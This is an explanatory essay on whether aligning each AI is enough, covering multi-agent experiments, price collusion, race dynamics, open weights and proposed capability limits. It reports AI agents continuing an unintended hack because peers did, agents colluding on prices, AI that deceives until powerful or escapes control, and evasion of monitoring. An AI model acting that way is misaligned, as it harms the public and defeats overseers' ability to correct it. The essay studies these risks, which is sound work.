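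Claude Sonnet 4 showed gaps about as large as those of Opus 4.1. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 generally showed none, but only because its single agents also scored poorly on ethics. GPT-5-mini also showed no gap, and its organisations often did worse at business than a single agent because the agents repeatedly failed to send emails in the right format. Neither result is much evidence that OpenAI's models would form well-behaved organisations.

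Opus 4.5 is the most encouraging case for people who think that aligning each AI would be enough. A better individual model closed much of the gap, which suggests that alignment can carry over from individuals to groups. The news task is a reason not to rely on this every time.

The experiment is also limited as evidence about catastrophe. "Misalignment" here means departing from a specification that Anthropic published, and the harms, such as predatory loans and fake news, are serious but far from mass death. It is also unclear whether the agents started out perfectly aligned. An agent that fully shared its operator's concern for the public would presumably ask what its market research was for, and tell somebody if its colleagues stopped answering its emails. Großmann, who cites this experiment and three other studies of AI groups, concedes that none of them establishes that its agents were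 perfectly aligned beforehand.

### Conformity and collusion

Agents may also influence one another when they have no separate jobs. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) simulated groups in which every agent ran the same model and held one of two opinions, such as support for nationalism or globalism. At each step, one agent saw a list of everyone else's opinions and chose which of the two to support, with no memory of its own earlier choice.

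Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, two numbers predicted these choices well in nearly every case. The number β measures how strongly an agent follows the majority, and h measures how far it leans towards opinion A by itself. If m is the share of the group that supports A minus the share that supports B, the probability that the agent chooses A is

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. Take β = 2 and h = 0.2. In an evenly divided group, m is 0 and the agent chooses A 69 per cent of the time. If 95 per cent of the group supports B, m is −0.9 and the agent chooses A only 6 per cent of the time. A large group that starts this way will stay with B for a very long time, although the same agents would have settled on A from an even start. With β = 2, a lean of more than about 0.27 would be enough to bring the group back to A.

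More than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs were vulnerable to this trap with Google's Gemma 3 27B, and about 30 per cent with GPT-5-mini. De Marzo and colleagues also added agents that never changed their minds. In one case, 35 of these agents converted a group of 50, which kept its new opinion after they left. On renewable energy, even 225 could not change the group's opinion permanently.

This counts as misalignment only in a weak sense, since De Marzo and colleagues call an agent aligned when it follows its own default opinion. Some of the choices were harmless, such as cats or dogs and tea or coffee. The agents also had no information except other agents' opinions. The renewable energy result suggests that agents with a strong enough conviction resist the crowd, so a model that very firmly objects to mass murder might resist too, but these simulations did not test that.

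Something similar has happened outside simulations. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to Großmann, the agents recognised that nobody had intended the attack, but continued. One of them reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". The incident suggests that being among other agents can make an agent's existing faults worse. It is not a case of good agents forming a bad group, because these agents were already misaligned.

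Adding well-behaved agents to a group does not reliably improve it. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) describes 1,584 simulations in 16 languages, in which the researchers varied the proportion of agents given prompts meant to make them safe. A higher proportion reduced what they call "collective pathology" in eight languages, including English, and increased it in the other eight, including Japanese. A model trained to behave more safely, rather than prompted to, might respond differently.

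In all these experiments, a group does something its operator or designer would not want. Agents that work for different owners can also cause harm by doing exactly what each owner wants. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) discusses AI agents that divide up a market or keep prices high without being told to collude.

Two petrol station owners might each tell an AI to maximise profit. Each station earns $800 a day if both charge a high price, and $500 if both charge a low one. A station that undercuts the other earns $1,000 for one day, until its rival responds, and then both earn $500. Each AI can work out that gaining $200 today is not worth losing $300 every day afterwards, so both keep the price high without needing to communicate. Drivers pay more, even though each AI is aligned with its owner.

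Pierucci and colleagues propose treating alignment as a property of the whole system. Rules would specify what each agent may do, what monitors can observe and which penalties apply, so that good behaviour becomes the most profitable choice. Governments already do something like this with competition law, but they usually look for evidence of an agreement, and the two petrol stations never made one. Better rules might solve this problem, but they would have to come from a public authority, since neither owner has any reason to want them.

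### Safety outside the model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in their 2024 AI Snake Oil essay *AI safety is not a model property*, arguing that safety depends mostly on where and how people use a model. Engineers in older fields tend to think this way. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) points out that engineers assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather, while researchers usually assess the most advanced AI models without a specific use in mind.

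Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a dangerous link. The email may be an ordinary reminder about a deadline. The danger is in the web page behind the link, which the model writing the email has no access to. A model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails, so the best defences are spam filters and browsers that block malicious sites. Similarly, they think the best place to stop someone from building a biological weapon is where that person tries to buy the materials.

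They allow some exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply, makes the less sweeping argument that some safety measures work best in the model and others in the system around it, so people have to decide case by case. This seems right, because a model cannot distinguish a marketing email from a phishing email but can often recognise a request for complete instructions for making nerve gas.

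In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor set out a broader view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change society greatly, but only as fast as people and organisations can adapt, and they expect humans to stay in control of important decisions. They consider catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they discuss. In their view, an AI would have to prove itself in many less dangerous roles long before it could do something disastrous. A robot that broke traffic laws because somebody told it to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible, for example, would never get a more important job.

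An AI that behaved well only until it had enough power would pass those early tests. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this deception as an engineering problem, which developers can tackle by examining the inside of a model and adding several layers of defence around it. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this and argues that controlling AI without aligning it is not enough.

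If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, alignment is insufficient, but it is also less necessary than most people in this debate believe, because the same defences outside the AI systems would protect against both misuse and misaligned AI. In his July 2026 talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that their normal-technology view holds unless there is some discontinuity, for example if AI begins to improve itself. People who fear catastrophe usually expect such a discontinuity. Institutions would have time to respond to the effects of many AI systems acting together if there were no discontinuity, but they might not if there were one.

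In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) now call for a wide range of defences, including alignment. They think resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from trouble, is the most neglected of these and should become central.

### Is alignment only meant to prevent catastrophe?

A defender of alignment could accept nearly all of this evidence and still think that alignment would be enough, on the grounds that it is meant to prevent catastrophe rather than lesser harms such as overpriced petrol. Fearnley and Habli, in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, describe how the word "safety" has expanded in discussions of AI to cover less severe harms and new kinds of harm. Someone who uses the word in this broad sense can easily show that alignment does not make AI safe, without saying anything about catastrophe.

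Großmann answers that this reply assumes people can identify catastrophic risks in advance. In a complicated society, small changes can spread, combine and cross thresholds that nobody knew about, so a harm that looks minor today could lead to something much worse.

The possibility that safe AI systems could be unsafe together is a good reason not to declare the world safe once each AI has passed its tests, but it does not show that a catastrophe is likely. Many harmful interactions are obvious and reversible. If the AI in every electric car in a city started charging the car as soon as power became cheap, the cars might cause a blackout, but engineers would restore the power and change the charging rules.

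Interactions between safe AI systems are more dangerous when nobody can undo their effects. Ten laboratories might each ask an aligned AI a reasonable question about how a virus spreads, and publish the answer. Together, the ten papers might explain how to make a pandemic virus, although no AI had seen more than a tenth of the work and no scientist had wanted a weapon. Nobody could withdraw the information, but a catastrophe would still require someone to use it, so the interaction makes misuse easier. Similarly, competition between companies with obedient AI could speed up the loss of human influence. The argument that safe systems can be unsafe together is stronger as a reason to take misuse and the loss of human influence more seriously than as evidence of a separate route to catastrophe.

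An experiment closer to the real worry would give an organisation of well-aligned agents a research project whose tasks were each harmless but would together produce a dangerous virus. The experimenters would use a safe substitute for the virus. A single agent that saw the full plan would probably refuse. If organisations refused as reliably, there would be much less reason to fear that aligned systems could cause a catastrophe together. Testing models one at a time would not be enough to rule out this danger if the organisations finished the project.

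## Whether the other problems can be left to aligned AI

Leaving every problem except alignment to a future AI works only if none of the other problems causes a catastrophe before that AI exists, and if the people in charge of it ask for its help and take its advice.

### Which problems can wait

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse doubt that aligned AI can be left to solve all the other problems. They criticise an "all or nothing" view on which humanity either fails to align AI and loses everything, or succeeds and has AI solve its other problems. They expect AI that can replace human researchers to speed up technological progress so much that people will face many "grand challenges" within a few years. These are developments that could make the future much better or worse, depending on how people handle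 them. Besides AI takeover, they include new weapons, seizures of power, the treatment of AI systems that might be conscious, and the division of resources in space.

To convey the speed, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years. About 200 days would separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first atomic test. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. People can't think ten times faster to keep up, so they also suggest picturing the century at its normal speed with everybody awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day.

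They expect this because human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the number of AI systems that the world's computers can run at a given level of ability grows about 25-fold a year. On their model, fitting a century of progress into a decade takes roughly 600 times as much research effort, which they raise to 10,000 times because experiments and equipment would hold researchers back. Once AI matches human researchers, even fivefold growth each year would multiply its effort about ten million times in a decade. That is about a thousand times what they estimate is needed, although the allowance for experiments is a guess and some fields would move much faster than others.

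MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some work can wait. Searching for new drugs without AI makes little sense if AI will soon do it far better, and they expect nanotechnology to arrive late enough for AI to help manage it. People need to act earlier if a challenge will arrive before AI can deal with it, or if the opportunity to deal with it will have passed by then.

People who already have money, political office and soldiers might be able to seize power before superintelligence exists, with help from an AI that would be too weak to take over by itself if it were misaligned. They would then control the superintelligence that came later, and nobody else could use it to restore democracy.

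Other opportunities pass because institutions are slow. Treaties take years to negotiate, and the last major agreement on space has lasted nearly sixty years. Politicians also serve terms of several years, so the people in office when AI research takes off may make most of the important decisions.

Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose the United States has an 80 per cent chance of building superintelligence first, China has a 20 per cent chance, and the winner can take everything. They could agree now to split power and resources 80 to 20, whoever wins. If each country values a share at its square root, so that each additional gain matters less than the one before, the deal is worth 0.89 to the United States, compared with 0.80 for taking its chances, and 0.45 to China, compared with 0.20. Both would therefore do better by agreeing. But once the United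 States had won, sharing would lower its payoff from 1 to 0.89, and it would have no selfish reason to agree. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that making such a promise binding would be very hard, though AI might help.

### How much time there might be

The best recent evidence on the pace of AI research comes from METR, which investigated the hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents. METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's team examined test results for released and unreleased models, reviewed data on computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration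 to help from AI.

The estimate could be far off. Lorica reports that different ways of analysing the test scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, and progress on these may be a poor guide to progress on messier work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the team had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

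Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, although Anthropic removed the analysis behind this finding too. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the removed evidence. Her extrapolation is a weak forecast, as she acknowledges by calling it naive, but it is a good reason not to assume that governments have decades to act.

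Faster research would bring both dangers and defences sooner. Suppose a dangerous technology is four years away, a defence designed by AI is six years away, and a treaty would take three years to negotiate. The treaty would be ready a year before the technology arrives. If AI doubles the pace of research, the technology arrives in two years and the defence in three. The gap between them shrinks from two years to one, but the treaty still takes three years, so nothing protects people during that year.

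### Biology before superintelligence

*AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) responds to people who want to build superintelligence quickly because it could save humanity from an engineered plague. It argues that nobody yet knows how to make a pathogen that would kill everyone, and that AI will lead to this knowledge sooner by speeding up biology in general. Training AI to refuse requests for weapons would not prevent this, because a murderous scientist could learn from ordinary published research. If humanity would otherwise have gained the knowledge within a hundred years, and AI shortens that to ten, governments have a tenth of the time to prepare.

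The essay argues that the danger would last until AI was powerful enough to stop any attack. Building such an AI quickly would shorten the exposure to plagues but leave less time to align it. If researchers had already solved alignment, moving quickly would be less frightening. But the AI would still need enough control over people to stop anyone from misusing biology, and the essay argues that a government probably could not hold such an AI without becoming totalitarian.

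Several readers disagreed. One objected that the essay assumes AI would speed up dangerous research but not the work of managing it. Another thought defenders could keep ahead of attackers in software, but was much less confident about biology, where defenders might have to protect every living thing. A third thought developers could steer AI towards monitoring and defence, which might gain a lot of time.

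Defences could make the difference between a yearly risk of one in ten and one in a million, though the essay is right that they can't reduce the risk to zero once people know how to make such a pathogen. Governments could already stockpile protective equipment, clean the air in public buildings and test sewage for new viruses, all without superintelligence. One of the readers complained that they had mostly failed to do this even after Covid-19.

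### Advice that people don't take

A participant in another forum discussion gave research on dangerous viruses as an example of a problem that better technology would not solve. In gain-of-function experiments, scientists make a virus spread more easily or cause worse disease, hoping to learn which natural viruses could start a pandemic. The participant thought the risk of a leak far outweighed the benefits, and pointed out that governments had funded the work, so they were hardly trying and failing to stop it.

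The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* describes a long dispute among scientists and officials that led to a new US policy in May 2024. A year later, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function experiments until they had a stricter policy. So warnings can eventually change policy, but critics had been warning about these experiments for more than a decade. The order also followed a change of government and a pandemic that some people blame on a laboratory.

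An AI with a long record of accurate forecasts might settle how likely a leak is, but people would still stand to gain or lose different amounts from the experiment. Suppose an experiment has one chance in 10,000 of starting a pandemic that kills ten million people, which is an average of 1,000 deaths. The scientist in charge has only about one chance in eight million of dying as a result, and the experiment might make their career. An honest AI would report both numbers, and the scientist might still go ahead unless a rule forbade it.

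Another participant was more hopeful, thinking that even an unwise owner of a powerful AI would only have to want to survive and ask the AI how to prevent catastrophes. The AI might then suggest a campaign to persuade officials to end the riskiest research. The first participant replied that rich people and the heads of AI companies already employ brilliant staff and hardly ever ask them this question. This participant also thought that an owner whose AI offered to change millions of minds would probably say no, having seen such plans go wrong in films. The optimist thought owners would agree once they heard that milder options probably wouldn't work.

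The optimist's case is fairly convincing for a plague that could kill the AI's owner, because the owner has a selfish reason to use the AI to stop it. The case is much weaker when other people's suffering does not affect the owner. An AI that can persuade officials of something true can also persuade them of something false. If the AI decides for itself what officials should believe, the public has to rely on its judgement, and making an AI obedient does not give it good judgement.

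Leaders may also be unable or unwilling to use good advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that officials often choose advisers for their loyalty, and that in 2025 American and British civil servants who handled sensitive matters could not easily use the best AI models. They recommend starting to change purchasing rules and train staff before the advice is urgently needed, because both would take time.

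### Fixed values or a correctable AI

Even leaders who wanted an AI's help would have to decide how far it should obey them. One forum essay presents this as a dilemma. If developers fix the AI's values permanently, they have to settle the difficult moral questions first, because nobody can correct a mistake afterwards. If they keep the AI correctable, so that people can change its aims or shut it down, humanity would have time for a "long reflection", the philosopher Toby Ord's proposal that people work out what they want before doing anything irreversible. But whoever first controls a correctable superintelligence could use it to take over the world, and if everyone had one, some people would do terrible things with it.

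Asking the superintelligence how it ought to behave may not help. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* points out that the AI would first need instructions on how to judge the answer, and that its operators might not be clever enough to check the result. These problems don't make it impossible to learn from the AI, since people often learn from experts they can't fully check. But patients can see whether a doctor's treatments work, and it is much harder to see whether a superintelligence has found the right theory of justice.

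Developers could partly avoid this dilemma by making an AI correctable in most respects and fixed in a few. MacAskill and Moorhouse want developers to decide in advance what an AI should do in rare situations with very high stakes, and suggest that it might refuse to help with extreme grabs for power even when they are legal. They ask what an AI should do if it is instructed to obey both the US constitution and the president, and the president gives an order that may be unconstitutional. Deciding how sure the AI must be before it refuses is hard, but much easier than settling the whole of ethics.

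Requiring several people to approve any retraining would protect such refusals, but it could also make mistakes harder to correct. Suppose each person independently has a 10 per cent chance of being willing to join a plot and a 30 per cent chance of wrongly opposing a correction the AI needs.

| Approvals needed | Chance that plotters have enough votes | Chance that a needed correction fails |
|---|---|---|
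| One person decides | 1 in 10 | 30% |
| 5 of 9 people | About 1 in 1,100 | 10% |
| 8 of 9 people | About 1 in 12 million | 80% |

A simple majority does better than a single person on both counts. Requiring nearly everyone to agree protects even better against plotters but makes the AI almost impossible to correct, which brings back the problem of fixed values.

Real committees would do worse than this. If one president appointed all nine members, they might plot together or make the same mistakes. They might also agree to share power among themselves and exclude everyone else, as the committee in *AI 2027* could have done. It would be better to draw members from rival parties or countries. The bargain over an 80 to 20 split shows why the rivals would have to agree to this before anyone had won.

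So a middle course seems possible before anyone completes moral philosophy. The forum essay also allows for one but describes it as very far off. Somebody would have to choose which rules are fixed, who can change the rest, and how outsiders can check that the AI follows them. An aligned AI could help draft this arrangement, but whoever controlled the AI would already have the power that the arrangement was supposed to limit.

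### What an obedient AI might leave alone

Sharing control among rivals would not correct a moral mistake they all make. Most people in medieval Europe would have rejected values that are now widespread, such as acceptance of homosexuality, and people today may be making mistakes that their descendants will find just as obvious. An AI that acted on everyone's considered wishes might notice these mistakes, but an obedient one would help correct them only if its operators asked.

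If a poultry company asks an obedient AI for a cheaper way to raise chickens, the AI might find one that makes the birds' lives worse. The AI would have done what it was asked, and the company and its customers would have done what they meant to do. Many wild animals also starve or die of disease, and people could unintentionally spread this suffering by taking ecosystems to other planets. An AI might know how to prevent it, but many people think humans should leave nature alone, so they might never ask.

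The welfare of AI systems is harder still, because nobody knows whether they can have experiences. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect companies to face two opposite pressures. Customers will want companions that seem to have feelings, whether or not the companions have any. But if AI systems had rights, their owners might lose money, so developers may train them to say that they feel nothing or that they enjoy serving people. An AI's statements about its own experience would then be poor evidence of whether it has any. Researchers could ask an obedient AI to help them study consciousness, but the companies best able to pay for the work might prefer not to know whether their systems are conscious.

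Giving AI systems rights too readily would also carry risks. If each copy had a vote, a model that copied itself a billion times could outvote most countries. Letting AI systems own property might make it easier for them to take over, although a system that could pursue its aims openly would have less reason to deceive people. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore prioritize researching which rights would be desirable and getting people to take the question seriously.

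Mistreating animals or AI systems need not kill people or end human control. The essay about fixed and correctable AI includes these problems because it defines catastrophe more broadly, as the permanent loss of most of what the future could have been. By that standard, the worst mistakes are those nobody can reverse. If people remain free to change their minds, a later generation can close farms that mistreat animals or give AI systems legal protection, although this does nothing for those who have already suffered. If a government builds its present values into the AI that runs its army and courts, the mistake could last indefinitely. It is therefore safer to postpone the moral questions than the decision about who can correct the AI.

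### The case for a pause

The same essay lists eight problems that could remain after alignment: misuse, moral error, the treatment of animals, the treatment of AI systems, seizures of power, mass unemployment, the gradual loss of human influence, and conflicts that cause suffering on a vast scale. If any one of them could ruin the future, solving another does only a little good. The essay concludes that a worldwide pause on building superintelligence would help with all of them at once, because each takes time to solve.

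Suppose each of the eight problems has an independent 10 per cent chance of ending in disaster. The chance that all of them go well is then 43 per cent. Completely solving one would raise this to 48 per cent, while a pause that halved every risk would raise it to 66 per cent. But a campaign for a pause might fail. If it has a one in five chance of success, it helps about as much as solving one problem for certain. The real problems also overlap. Preventing coups, for example, might make it easier to correct moral mistakes, so working on one problem could help more than it does in this calculation.

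A pause would help with some problems more than others. Diplomats could use five years to negotiate a treaty, but philosophers have disagreed about the foundations of ethics for more than two thousand years and might still disagree after five more. Factory farms would stay open during the pause. People could also waste the time, as governments did when they neglected to prepare for pandemics.

The main objection is that such a pause is unattainable. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasts METR's finding with calls by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow down. The contrast suggests that wanting to slow down is not enough without rules that bind competitors. It doesn't prove that Anthropic would reject a pause that applied to everyone, since stopping alone would mostly let its rivals catch up.

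Those rules would probably limit computing power, because inspectors can count chips. Developers might get around the limit by finding methods that need fewer chips. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, after a little over four years, developers could build the same dangerous system with a hundredth of the computing power. In *yams's shortform*, the forum user yams thinks a well-designed agreement is unlikely to fail this way, and asks why the world would do better without a pause. Restrictions on large experiments would probably also slow the search for better methods, but an agreement that limited only chips would still need stricter limits every year.

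The forum essay concedes that a pause on all superintelligence work would be difficult to achieve and that campaigning for one may not be the best use of effort, but it says a pause would probably be easier than solving every other problem at full speed. That may be true, but there are other options. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider milder ways to slow down, such as compulsory safety tests before companies release a model. They also suggest that a leading country could build a large lead and use it to go slowly, if it could convince its rivals that it would share the benefits. Another of their suggestions is to speed up some AI research now, so that fewer easy improvements remain for AI to make all at once later. This contradicts the case for a pause, and it looks risky if METR is right that AI is already accelerating the research.

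A short delay could matter a lot if people had already begun to prepare. In the example where the treaty takes three years and the dangerous technology arrives in two, slowing the technology by one year would give people enough time to complete the treaty.

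## Whether developers would use a working method and keep the safety it buys

A company might know how to align its AI and choose not to, because the work would set it back months in a race with its rivals. A company that did the work might then feel safe enough to release more powerful systems than it otherwise would, which would bring back some of the danger.

### A developer in a hurry

AI researchers sometimes guess how hard alignment is by comparing it to past engineering feats, with the steam engine near the easy end of the scale. An alignment researcher at Anthropic wrote that failing at a problem that easy would be embarrassing, and did not expect it to happen. A forum essay from January 2026 disagreed, arguing that people could fail even at an easy problem if they had only one attempt or rushed too much.

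Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, but Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot did not build the first steam-powered vehicle until 1769. It had no brakes, which pumps had never needed, and Cugnot is said to have driven it into a wall. In the essay's thought experiment, someone must build that vehicle in 1765, knowing only about pumps, and will die if they get anything wrong. A developer could face a similar problem if a method that worked on its last AI failed on a much more intelligent one. The fault might be as easy to fix as missing brakes, but the AI might escape before anybody noticed the fault.

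In the essay's other story, the leading developer knows how to align a superintelligence. The work is fairly easy but takes time, and the company skips it because its chief executive fears a competitor or wants power. The author says no leading company has credibly shown that it would do the right thing, and puts the chance of extinction from misaligned AI at 10 per cent even if alignment is easy and the methods carry over to superintelligence. That is an off-the-cuff guess, but someone who trusted developers to use a working method would presumably have guessed much lower.

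### Whether self-interest would be enough

AI company managers have a stronger reason to be careful than most polluters, because an AI that kills everybody would kill them too, while a factory owner can live away from the factory's pollution. Companies also have commercial reasons to make AI do what customers ask. Chatbots became polite and helpful largely through training in which people rate a model's answers, and companies adopted that method quickly because it made their products better.

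When safety is expensive, self-interest is less likely to lead companies to choose it. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) uses Christiano's term "safety tax" for the extra cost of deploying an aligned system instead of an equivalent unaligned one. If the tax is close to zero, nearly every company will deploy the aligned system. If alignment adds half a year of testing, a company has to weigh the danger of skipping it against the loss of its lead.

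A blog post on the same line of research, *Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors*, gives a formula for this choice. A developer's payoff is

(chance that nobody causes a disaster) × (developer's share of total performance) − (chance of a disaster) × d − spending

where d is the cost of a disaster to that developer, compared with a prize worth 1. Suppose there are two developers who spend the same amount. A careful developer has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster and achieves a performance of 1. A hurried one has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster and achieves a performance of 3. If d is 2.1, the payoffs before spending are as follows.

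| The developer's choice | Payoff if the rival is careful | Payoff if the rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Be careful | 0.448 | −0.006 |
| Hurry | 0.439 | 0.006 |

Each developer prefers to be careful if it expects the other to be careful. If it expects the other to hurry, hurrying is slightly better, because the danger is already high and it can at least compete for the prize. If both hurry, both end up with almost nothing, and the chance of disaster rises from 2 to 19 per cent. So the fear that a rival will hurry can be enough to stop companies from using a working method, even when both understand the danger and neither wants a race.

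Doubt about the danger makes developers more likely to hurry. The post defines d as the loss a developer will suffer, or thinks it will suffer, in a disaster. In this example, if managers think that loss would be less than twice the value of the prize, hurrying is the better choice for them whatever the rival does. The formula also leaves out everyone else's losses, so harm to the public would not change the company's choice even if it were a million times greater than the company's own loss.

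Someone who expects to die with everyone else should set d very high, but a chief executive who hopes AI will cure ageing may also value the prize very highly.

People seem to take more risks when they are losing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind in a simulated race made players more likely to choose unsafe development. Players in such an experiment aren't risking their lives, so it is weak evidence of how a company would act when extinction is a risk. But it suggests watching the companies in second and third place as closely as the leader.

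*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* concludes that, under many assumptions, a government offering cheap computing power should give it to the developer that cares less about safety, because that developer might cut its safety work more to keep up than a careful one would. But rewarding carelessness would be hard to defend in public, and developers might start to look careless on purpose.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that if competing states are only moderately hostile, or the one behind isn't very capable, the one behind does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

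*Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)*, an essay about the probability of catastrophe, argues that new safety methods could do harm if nobody has to use them. Careful companies would adopt them and slow down, while reckless ones would carry on and take the lead. The essay acknowledges that its weakest step may be the claim that safety slows companies down, and that this process has not gone far, since the leading companies have similar capabilities despite their different attitudes to safety. The argument is stronger for methods that slow companies down more, and it supports making safety methods compulsory.

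Competition doesn't always make AI more dangerous, because legal liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable systems can all change its effect (*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, 2026). A hospital, for example, would probably pay more for an AI system that never makes up a dose. But these incentives reward reliability that customers can check, and a hospital can't check whether its AI would turn on people once it had enough power.

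### Models that anyone can retrain

Some companies publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. People can then run this "open-weight" model on their own computers, train it further, and share the result. Even a developer that aligned the model perfectly cannot recall it or make users keep it aligned.

Getting everyone who can build dangerous AI to use a method would therefore not be enough if they published the resulting models. Everyone able to modify a downloaded model would also have to leave its alignment intact. Modifying a model takes far less money and skill than building one, as Esvelt's cheap retraining of an open model showed. A retrained model would still be aligned with whoever had changed it, so the immediate danger is misuse. But an amateur who retrained a powerful AI to make as much money as possible could also give it unintended aims.

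Open-weight models were already in wide use before 2026. Meta announced in March 2025 that people had downloaded its Llama models more than a billion times, although one user can account for many downloads. Some of the attackers the NCSC described in 2026 used open-weight models. OpenAI expects open models from around the world to come close to today's most capable models and become broadly available.

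Publishing weights has benefits. Independent researchers can examine the models, and a company or government cannot cut people off from a model they already have, which makes it harder for a small group to keep AI to itself. The danger depends on how capable the open models become. If they stay well behind the best models, defenders will have better AI for some time before criminals get an equivalent. An alignment method that survived retraining would help much more, but it would have to withstand deliberate attempts to remove it.

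### Trying to agree on a limit

Companies that would be careful if their rivals were careful have a reason to negotiate. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing its models responsibly at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). In July, AI company employees had already asked the US government to help build a plan for slowing down, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

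On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), companies could relax the limits as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, but would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each threshold.

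Altman and Brockman think such limits would still be necessary if AI were aligned. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026), they warn that people may be unable to control even perfectly aligned AI if it is vastly beyond their understanding.

They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A model that typically gives the actual next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, while one that gives it a probability of one in five has a perplexity of 5. Researchers often use its logarithm, called the loss. Pachocki had proposed the measure the week before and published OpenAI's figures. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as accepting that this gives competitors a clearer picture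 of where OpenAI stands.

Sharing such figures could make it easier to keep a slower pace. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster. When the firms can hide what their AI can do, restraint is harder to maintain, presumably because each may suspect the other of cheating.

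Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed shared measures and published Anthropic's loss figures, but argued that loss is a poor basis for a limit. Loss measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, so it does not cover the later reinforcement learning that trains the model to write code or solve scientific problems.

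*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures behind this objection. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, about 0.90, but score 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of an index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.88, but scores only 137. A limit set between those two losses would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan also fears that such a limit would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, which might be less safe.

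Kaplan would instead combine a measure of capability after all training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors working inside the companies would check the results. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to admit evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access similar to what its own risk assessors have. The two companies therefore disagree mainly about what to measure.

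Companies could also cheat on a perplexity limit. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that is very capable but never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z, so it would appear very weak. Auditors would notice this trick, but subtler ones might be hard to tell from ordinary changes in training.

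Larsen and his co-authors also worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them. A company that broke the agreement, or a thief who stole the methods, could then catch up very quickly. Larsen and his co-authors still favour a limit on perplexity if a reasonable third party judges compliance, because it would slow development now and companies could improve the rules later.

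Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. In the two-developer example, checking alone would be enough when d is 2.1, because each developer wants to be careful once it knows that the other is. If d were 1.5, each would be tempted to hurry even if it knew the other was being careful, so the agreement would also need a penalty. A fine of 5 per cent of the prize would remove the temptation, as long as the other developer kept to the agreement.

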